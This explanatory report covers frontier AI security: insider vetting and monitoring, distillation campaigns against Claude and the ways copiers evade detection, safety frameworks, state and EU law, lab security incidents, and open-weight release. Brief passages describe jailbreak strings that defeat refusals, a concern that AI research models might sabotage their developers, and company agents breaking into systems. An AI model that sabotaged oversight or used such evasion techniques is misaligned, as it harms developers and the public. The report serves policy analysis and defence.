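At ISL3, monitoring software learns how each employee normally works and raises an alert when this changes, for example when someone suddenly opens far more files than usual. Other tools look for confidential data leaving the company, such as Linwei Ding's uploads from Google. At ISL4, a security team combines records of building entry, travel, meetings and messages. Staff in powerful roles must take holidays, so that a colleague covering for them may notice something wrong. The company can also give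 people slightly different versions of a document, so that if one leaks, it knows where to start looking.

Even good monitoring flags mostly innocent people. In a hypothetical company where five of 5,000 employees are stealing secrets, software that flags 80% of thieves and 2% of everyone else would flag four thieves and about 100 innocent employees. An alert therefore justifies looking more closely at someone, but is a poor basis for accusing them.

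Employees who leave a company still remember its methods after they return their laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend confidentiality agreements and exit interviews that explain what remains secret, because former employees may not realise that something they know belongs to the company. These measures probably can't do much about general skill, which people inevitably take to their next job.

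At ISL4, the company also reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might reveal a sensitive insight. The review could delay publication of a safety finding, or give managers an excuse to hold back an embarrassing one. The whistleblower protection at ISL2 helps with the second problem if staff can use it to reach someone outside the review process.

### What secrecy costs

Dr Chen might get her answer within minutes at ISL1, but at ISL5 at least four people have to handle her request. She also never learns what the summary leaves out, and she can't ask the inventors because she doesn't know who they are. If the recipe depends on a property of the data that its inventors didn't think to mention, she may make the wrong decision. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that strict compartments are particularly hard to reconcile with AI research, because researchers often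 need to combine ideas from different areas.

Their experts disagreed about whether this is worth it, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They also disagreed about shielded rooms and soundproofing, which most of the former intelligence staff considered essential but some cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or a poor use of money.

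How strictly a company protects a method should depend on how long the secret stays valuable. Slowing down a whole research team to protect a method makes little sense if competitors will discover it within a month anyway. Strict compartments make more sense for an insight that could give a rival years of progress or make it easier to build a weapon. But a company may not know which kind of secret it has until competitors publish the same idea or fail to find it.

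Secrecy also weakens the open culture that helped the field advance. Google researchers, for example, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A company that stops publishing loses outsiders' corrections and perhaps some recruits who want public credit for their work. It could keep publishing safety research while guarding methods that make models more capable, but the two overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, made models both more useful and easier to steer towards what people want.

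### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Some of these rules affect people differently depending on where they come from. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, such as the US, and staff who are foreign nationals would not routinely receive them. The travel limits and the duty to report relationships at ISL4 would also be harder on employees with family abroad.

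The argument for such rules is that a government has more power over someone whose relatives live under its control, and can threaten even an employee who has no wish to spy. Ding and Alfozan, the two engineers in the best-known recent US cases, are both foreign nationals with ties to their home countries, although a judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

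Two cases can't show how likely foreign-born employees are to steal secrets, especially if investigators watch foreign-born employees more closely. A rule based on nationality would have missed Montes and Hanssen, who were both Americans. It would also exclude many loyal researchers, some of whom might move to a company abroad and take their knowledge with them. An employee under pressure from a foreign government is also less likely to report it if she expects to lose her job.

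These arguments favour applying the same rules to everyone with access to a given secret and checking for specific pressures, such as debts or threats to relatives. A ban based on nationality is easier to defend when it covers a few insights with clear military uses than when it covers a whole research department.

### How distillation works

Compartments and vetting don't protect the skills that a company sells to its customers. Suppose a developer wants its model to write better code. It can send a stronger model thousands of programming problems, save the answers, discard the bad ones, and train its own model to reproduce the rest. For each token of a saved answer, the training software calculates a loss:

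**Loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)**

If the student gave that token a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3, and if it gave it a 90% chance, the loss is 0.1. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, and over many examples the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would.

A developer can also use the teacher model without copying its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that used Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, copiers also collect tasks for this kind of training.

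The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says distillation can transfer capabilities to a smaller model with "minimal performance loss". But the smaller model probably learns much less about subjects the copier never asked about. The copier also doesn't get the original model's weights, training code or chips, and needs a reasonably good model of its own to start with. Recovering actual weights from a model's answers is much harder, though researchers have extracted one component of some OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, which links tokens to the numbers the model works with.

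Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This seems plausible, because a copier can leave refusals out of the training data. But the copier can also add its own safeguards, and Anthropic gives no test results for the three companies' models.

### What Anthropic and US agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 per account.

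| Company | Exchanges | Skills it allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using computers and other tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while it was still copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same activity on their platforms. Its post summarises this evidence but doesn't include records outsiders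 could check.

Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic says the campaign involved 28.8 million queries and nearly 25,000 accounts, which would make it larger than the other three combined.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They think the Chinese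 government probably knew about it, but do not say that the government ordered it.

The advisory lists the US models that each company allegedly copied, but parts of the lists are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on every detail, but they don't refute the main accusation.

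TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's allegations, and none of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment in September. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

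### Ordinary practice or theft?

Distillation is routine within companies, and at least one US developer seems to have distilled a competitor's model. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Critics can also point out that AI companies trained their models on text by millions of people, mostly without asking their permission.

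Anthropic accepts distillation as a method but objects to companies using fraudulent accounts to copy a competitor's model, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post alleges only breaches of its own rules. A breach of contract is less serious than the theft of trade secrets for which a jury convicted Ding, and customers pay for the answers they receive.

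The objection is a good reason not to call all distillation theft. It also suggests that US companies hold Chinese rivals to a standard they haven't always applied to each other. But it doesn't address the safety concern, because if copying spreads a dangerous skill to a model without safeguards, the harm is the same however common the practice is and whether the copier is Chinese or American.

### How much of rivals' progress does it explain?

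Anthropic says the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Measuring this would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the copied data. Anthropic's post contains no such comparison, and the US agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

The number of exchanges isn't a good measure either. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million tokens, or 0.003% of a ten-trillion-token training set. That is far too little to build a model from scratch, but fine-tuning needs much less data, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could noticeably improve a particular skill.

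DeepSeek's low costs also have other explanations. The agencies call its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of V3 and R1 at least partly to better algorithms, in which they include distillation from reasoning models.

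Anthropic has a stake in this question because it supports US export controls on AI chips. Rapid progress by Chinese companies suggests that these controls don't work well, unless the progress comes from copying American models. Anthropic adds that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too.

Distillation probably saved these companies time and money on specific skills, especially coding and reasoning. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that it found Claude's answers useful. The public evidence doesn't show that the companies would have fallen far behind without distillation.

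### How developers try to stop it

A single request for help with data analysis seems harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises further warning signs that the agencies suggest, including accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details.

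Copiers can hide by spreading their requests across many accounts. If a company sent 13 million requests from 20,000 accounts over three months, each account would send only about seven a day. Many ordinary customers send more than that, so limits on individual accounts would barely affect the company. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

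Developers therefore need to compare accounts with each other and share what they find, because one copier may use several cloud providers and AI companies, each of which sees only part of the activity. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that copiers used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks also inconvenience honest students and small companies.

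The agencies also recommend making the answers less useful for training. A developer can show less of the model's reasoning, vary its style, or quietly send suspected copiers to a weaker model. It can also use differential privacy, which here means adding controlled random noise to outputs, although too much noise makes the answers worse for everyone.

Secretly changing answers is the most questionable of these measures. The Next Web points out that when a developer mistakes an ordinary customer for a copier, that customer gets worse answers without knowing it. The harm could be serious if the customer is using the model to check medical or safety-critical work. A visible block would at least let the customer appeal. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, since testing a secretly weakened model would give the wrong result. Copiers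 may notice the changes anyway, as some already check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures, according to the agencies.

A developer can rule out this kind of copying only by not offering the model to outsiders, which means giving up the revenue from it. A less costly option is to offer the most dangerous skills only to customers whose identity the developer has verified. Those customers could still copy the answers, but the developer has far fewer accounts to watch, and banned accounts are harder to replace.

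## What have developers promised, what does the law require, and do they comply?

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety framework that promises stronger security for more dangerous models. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven included measures to protect model weights, but only eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model because its safeguards weren't ready.

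The table compares the promises of five companies. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Company and version | What triggers tighter security | Attackers it should stop | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Opportunistic thieves | Sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, under its 2025 standard |
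| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Ability to add severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-funded groups other than states | Leading states, until a model can automate AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Not named | Not named |
| Meta, 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk from cyberattacks or from chemical or biological weapons | Hackers and thieves in general | Not named |
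| xAI, 2025 | No separate trigger | Motivated attackers other than states | States |

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it uses the same levels. For a model that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. These levels refer to RAND's goals, not its specific benchmarks, so Google DeepMind doesn't promise, for example, to let only 20 people copy the weights.

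Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking. It still recommends only Level 2+ security, arguing that defenders could use AI to protect themselves and that stricter security would slow innovation. This is reasonable if hospitals, utilities and other likely targets adopt such defences quickly, but a thief could attack any that don't.

The framework also allows Google DeepMind to accept less security than it recommends if the company judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give to similar models. If every company used its competitors as the benchmark, they could all stay below the recommended level without breaking their own policies.

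OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model needs security controls during development once it reaches High in any of the three areas in the table. Critical capabilities also require safeguards during development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them.

That gap became important in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did tighten its safeguards, but it was deciding what its highest threshold required while it already had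 a model that might have crossed it.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's policy began in 2023 with commitments the company calls "if-then". If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. One set of these safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), has one standard for preventing misuse by customers and another for preventing theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

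Anthropic narrowed the security standard that same month. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, than from theft. It added that only a few employees might be able to steal the weights. For models that can do AI research, it was mainly worried that the models themselves would sabotage the company's work.

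This reasoning holds if the thief keeps the model private. But a single employee who posted the weights online would give many people an unguarded model at once.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. These recommendations apply to two kinds of model:

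- models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon
- models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress

The recommendations for the second kind also call for much stronger protection against insiders than ASL-3 does. They include controls that would stop even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe.

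Anthropic promises that at that stage it will pursue ambitious research projects on protecting itself against the best-funded attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. A separate roadmap sets more detailed targets, which Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new one requires it to delay a highly capable model that lacks them only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead, and only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. It explains that if a careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

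That explanation is more convincing for pauses than for security. A company that protects its best model keeps it from thieves whatever its competitors do, and the benefit is small only if thieves can steal a similar model more easily elsewhere. The better reason for not promising SL4 is probably that Anthropic's research would slow down while its competitors carried on as before.

### What the law requires

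The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (METR, 2025).

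Under the code, a company has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. It can choose its own measures if they meet that goal. An earlier template from METR called for at least RAND's SL3, but the code doesn't set a RAND level, so two companies could sign it and prepare for quite different attackers.

The code's security commitment ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, since they no longer need protection from theft. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. A developer that publishes the weights of a highly capable model must still meet its other duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing severe risks.

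The European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office and, since August 2026, has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but the Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU whether or not they sign.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't specify how strong this protection must be, so it holds companies only to their own promises. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.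 That is little for a company that earns billions, but the company might also lose customers if it is publicly found to have broken its word.

A company that must comply with whatever it publishes has a reason to publish something vague. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal compliance documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document in May and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

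OpenAI's version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, promises "appropriate security mitigations" and gives examples for unreleased weights, including encryption, detailed logging, and approval by several people. A regulator could check whether OpenAI uses encryption, but would struggle to show that its overall security wasn't "appropriate". Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy wouldn't necessarily violate SB 53 unless the legal document repeats it.

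SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. However, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A spy agency could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft under this law, even if the developer knew about it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's approach and requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

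Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. Audits would address the main weakness of the other two state laws, which mostly rely on a company's own description of its security.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If a company chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor examines, the accord might add little to the security certificates that companies already pay for.

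### Years of warnings at OpenAI

The best public evidence on how a developer's security works in practice comes from people inside OpenAI. According to the November 2026 report in The Indian Express, five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

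Much of the criticism concerned how much ordinary employees could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, or "monorepo", so anyone with access to the code could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. This is close to the opposite of the need-to-know sharing that RAND recommends from ISL2 onwards. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred spies in the past, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Staff also kept much of the company's research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

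Three people told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated test environments) where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company didn't always check the changes for security problems. The report doesn't establish that such a change enabled the July break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. One of the five sources agreed that access has been restricted. According to one person, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

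Most of the sources are anonymous and some may have left on bad terms, so their account could be one-sided. But OpenAI's reply mostly describes improvements and doesn't deny the earlier problems. Hacktron's July break-in also supports part of the criticism, since the researchers reached the shared repository through an employee's ChatGPT account.

Two months before that break-in, OpenAI's governance framework said the company tightly manages access and continuously monitors its systems. It described a security programme "aligned with" ISO 27001 and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. OpenAI may well have met these standards, since they don't limit how many employees can read the code.

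OpenAI evidently took the problem seriously when it moved a quarter of its production engineers, after its own agents and outside researchers had broken into systems that summer. But it probably wouldn't have needed to move so many people so quickly if it had acted on the earlier warnings. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that with such tense competition, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

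### What Anthropic has done

Former employees have told the press less about Anthropic's security, so the public record depends more on the company's own account. In a post on 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These steps delayed Anthropic's work, which makes them more convincing than a general statement that it takes security seriously. However, they mainly guard against a model breaking into other organisations' systems during training or testing, and do little to stop a spy from stealing Anthropic's model weights.

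Cathedral's break-in is rough outside evidence about another part of Anthropic's security. The Responsible Scaling Policy lists central controls on third-party applications among the likely precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, and Cathedral got in through such applications. But Cathedral isn't known to have reached any weights, so Anthropic may still have kept its promise to protect them.

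A change to the policy in July 2026 shows how security can conflict with accountability. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers its models safe enough, and it used to share unredacted copies with all staff who had regular clearance. The policy now only requires it to share them with 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing company to distribute widely. This follows RAND's advice to compartmentalize sensitive information, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a published report omits something important.

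### Why outsiders can't check most claims

A developer has good reason not to publish a detailed plan of its defences, since a thief could use it to look for gaps. So outsiders mostly see descriptions general enough to fit either strong or weak security.

The companies also reserve the right to interpret their own rules. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, welcomes the higher security level for misuse risks but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment and its "limited external accountability". Google tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks, but the framework doesn't promise to publish the results.

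Anthropic goes further than the other two by setting rules for outside review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisations shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI companies. They receive a nearly complete copy of the risk report and can publish their concerns, as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic must arrange a review only if a model has reached its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

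These reviewers also assess Anthropic's report, but the policy doesn't require them to test the company's defences. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but under the policy, this check doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". Anthropic could pass it by publishing every report on time, even if its security were poor.

OpenAI announced in November that Cathedral would help test its defences. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models alongside OpenAI's own security teams. This could find weaknesses, but it isn't independent verification. Cathedral's chief executive praised OpenAI for "setting an important example" in the announcement, before the work had begun.

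### What an independent audit would change

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests several things OpenAI could disclose without revealing details of its systems that would help attackers. The essay calls for transparent outside audits, or at least the results of simulated attacks. It says OpenAI should also name the attackers it plans to resist, explain why it thinks it can resist them, and report security incidents, which the essay says OpenAI has declined to do in the past. Even a short statement that a skilled team tried a particular kind of attack and failed would be more informative than a promise of "appropriate" security.

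How much such a statement should reassure people depends on the skill of the team. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious weakness. A team that finds such weaknesses 60% of the time examines the company and finds nothing. The chance that there is a weakness falls to:

**(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%**

A less skilled team that finds 20% of serious weaknesses would lower it only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a law that requires an audit without setting a standard for auditors may achieve little.

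A useful audit would also have to cover the right systems, so the auditor would need to choose what to examine, or at least confirm that the company hadn't left out the servers that hold its weights. Besides reading documents, the auditor would have to check the security directly. They could count how many people can copy the weights, try to move a harmless file of similar size out of the network, and see whether anyone notices.

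Audits have drawbacks. An auditor who knows the weaknesses of several developers would be an attractive target for spies, which is a good reason to use inspectors with security clearances, as Gekker and colleagues suggest. Testers also can't legally blackmail engineers or threaten their relatives, so an audit tests protection against hackers better than protection against a determined state. And the results go out of date as the company changes its systems or AI gets better at hacking.

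An auditor could publish the test's date, the systems tested, the type of attacker simulated and whether the company passed, and give the full results only to the company and a regulator. Customers and legislators could then tell whether a company had withstood a simulated attack by a crime syndicate or had only shown an auditor its written policies.

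## When should a developer withhold a model's weights?

A company with good security can keep its weights private, but it still has to decide whether to do so. It can also choose from several kinds of limits between full publication and complete secrecy.

### Forms a limit can take

| Limit | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No release | At most, use through an app or API | Users depend on the developer |
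| Delayed release | The weights, months or years later | A delay achieves little if nobody uses it to test or prepare |
| Release to vetted users | A download for approved people | One recipient can leak it to everyone |
| Smaller or filtered model | The weights of a less dangerous version | Users may be able to add the missing skill |
| Capability threshold | The weights of any model below a set level of danger | Tests can miss a skill |

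OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce disinformation. Between February and November 2019 it published four versions of increasing size, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during this period. The caution may have been unnecessary, but releasing the smaller versions first let OpenAI check for misuse before it published the largest.

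*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter form of staged release, in which the developer first offers each version only through an API and watches how people use it. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, it probably shouldn't publish the weights, because users could remove those safeguards.

Vetting can fail quickly, as it did when Meta's first LLaMA models leaked. A safer option for many studies is a "research API", which lets approved researchers fine-tune and examine a model on the developer's servers.

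Safety filtering works best when applied to the data before training. Users could easily disable the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so its maker, Stability AI, removed inappropriate images from the training data of later versions. A model that never learned a harmful skill is harder to misuse than one that learned to refuse requests for it, although someone with suitable data may still be able to teach the model that skill.

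The number of weights is an easy threshold to check, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that specialised drug-discovery tools, which are not general-purpose models, could help design chemical weapons.

### Who has to prove what

Most experts in GovAI's 2023 survey agreed that companies shouldn't open-source powerful models "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe". This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must withhold the weights if nobody knows how dangerous the model is. If a critic or government instead had to show that publication is dangerous, the developer could publish in case of doubt. People who agree on the facts about a model can therefore still disagree about publishing it, because they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

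The best argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that it can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings benefits worth 15 units and has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 100. Publishing now is worth 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 5 units on average. If the developer waits a year, it loses 3 units of benefit but learns whether the model is dangerous. It then publishes only a safe model, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 units on average. But if it learns nothing in that year and publishes anyway, it gets only 12 − 10 = 2 units on average and should have published at once. The burden therefore makes sense only if someone can gather the missing evidence; otherwise, the rule amounts to a ban.

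A developer could try to justify releasing a model's weights in three ways. It could show that the model lacks dangerous skills even after testers have removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it for harm, since some users will do both. It could show that people can already get the same harmful help elsewhere. Or it could show that existing defences would stop the resulting attacks.

Safety tests can't prove that a model's weights are safe to release. Suppose a red team makes 100 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, if 1,000 people each tried once with downloaded weights, about 30 would succeed. With an API, the developer might notice the first few successes and fix the problem. Users also sometimes discover new capabilities months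 after release, when they combine the model with other tools or find better ways to prompt it.

"Sufficiently safe" must mean that the remaining risk is acceptable. Seger and colleagues suggest combining fixed safety checks with estimates of the probability of accidents, as the nuclear industry does. But AI developers have no data on misuse comparable to the nuclear industry's decades of data on how pumps and valves fail.

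Seger and colleagues propose a less strict rule than the survey's. They want developers to withhold the weights if the risks outweigh the benefits, whereas the survey statement doesn't mention benefits. Their paper also comes from GovAI, and the survey's lead author, Jonas Schuett, co-wrote it, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

### The case for limits

Seger and colleagues accepted that open-sourcing had done more good than harm up to 2023, and they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They worried about models that might soon help people build weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

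Safeguards are likely to fail once people have a model's weights, because users can remove filters or fine-tune the model. They can also use the weights to find ways around its refusals. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of text that defeat a model's refusals, and the same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company that publishes its weights may therefore weaken its competitors' safeguards as well as its own.

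Flaws in a published model are also hard to fix. People usually want security updates for ordinary software because the flaws could hurt them. But a safety update for an AI model often removes an ability, and anyone who wants that ability has a reason not to install the update. Businesses that have built products on the old version may not know it has a problem.

Cost does little to prevent misuse of released weights, because running a model is much cheaper than training one. Seger and colleagues estimate that anyone could run the largest Llama 2 model on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Some misuse would need very little running time, since finding one serious flaw may be enough to disrupt some systems.

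Seger and colleagues also argue that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. Outside auditors and research APIs allow independent testing, and selected companies can build products on a model through an API. Citizens' assemblies, public seats on company boards, and taxes on AI profits could spread power and wealth more directly than publishing weights would. They think publication does the least for public influence over how society governs AI, because most people can't do much with the weights.

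These substitutes work less well for people the developer doesn't know or like. A company that chooses its own auditors may choose friendly ones, so Seger and colleagues want someone independent to select them. Some researchers also complain that fine-tuning through an API reveals too little about the model to support firm conclusions. OpenAI tried paying the public to report safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but few went beyond what its own testers had already found.

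### The case for publishing

Kapoor and colleagues start from what people can do with a model when they have their own copy. Scientists can examine its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some research requires a model without safety filters. Simulations of how people behave online, for example, have to include abusive posts. Hospitals and banks can use a model without sending confidential records to its developer, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it to their needs.

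Publishing a model's weights also changes who decides what the model may say. The developer of a closed model sets the rules for every user, including users in countries with different laws and customs. With open weights, other people can change those rules, for better or worse.

The argument that publishing weights increases competition is less certain. A small company can build on a published model without paying its developer, but it still needs chips. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect open models to do much to reduce the dominance of the few firms in that market, and they call the economic benefits of open models largely undocumented. The developer may also gain a good deal from publishing, because it can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

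Independence from foreign suppliers is the benefit that Seger and colleagues' alternatives are least able to replace. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in the Hindustan Times, argues that relying on a single supplier "lets one government switch off national capability overnight". A research API or an approved auditor doesn't remove that risk, because the model stays on someone else's servers. A downloaded copy keeps working, although its users still depend on the publisher for better versions. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, says that American companies publish weights too irregularly for others to plan around.

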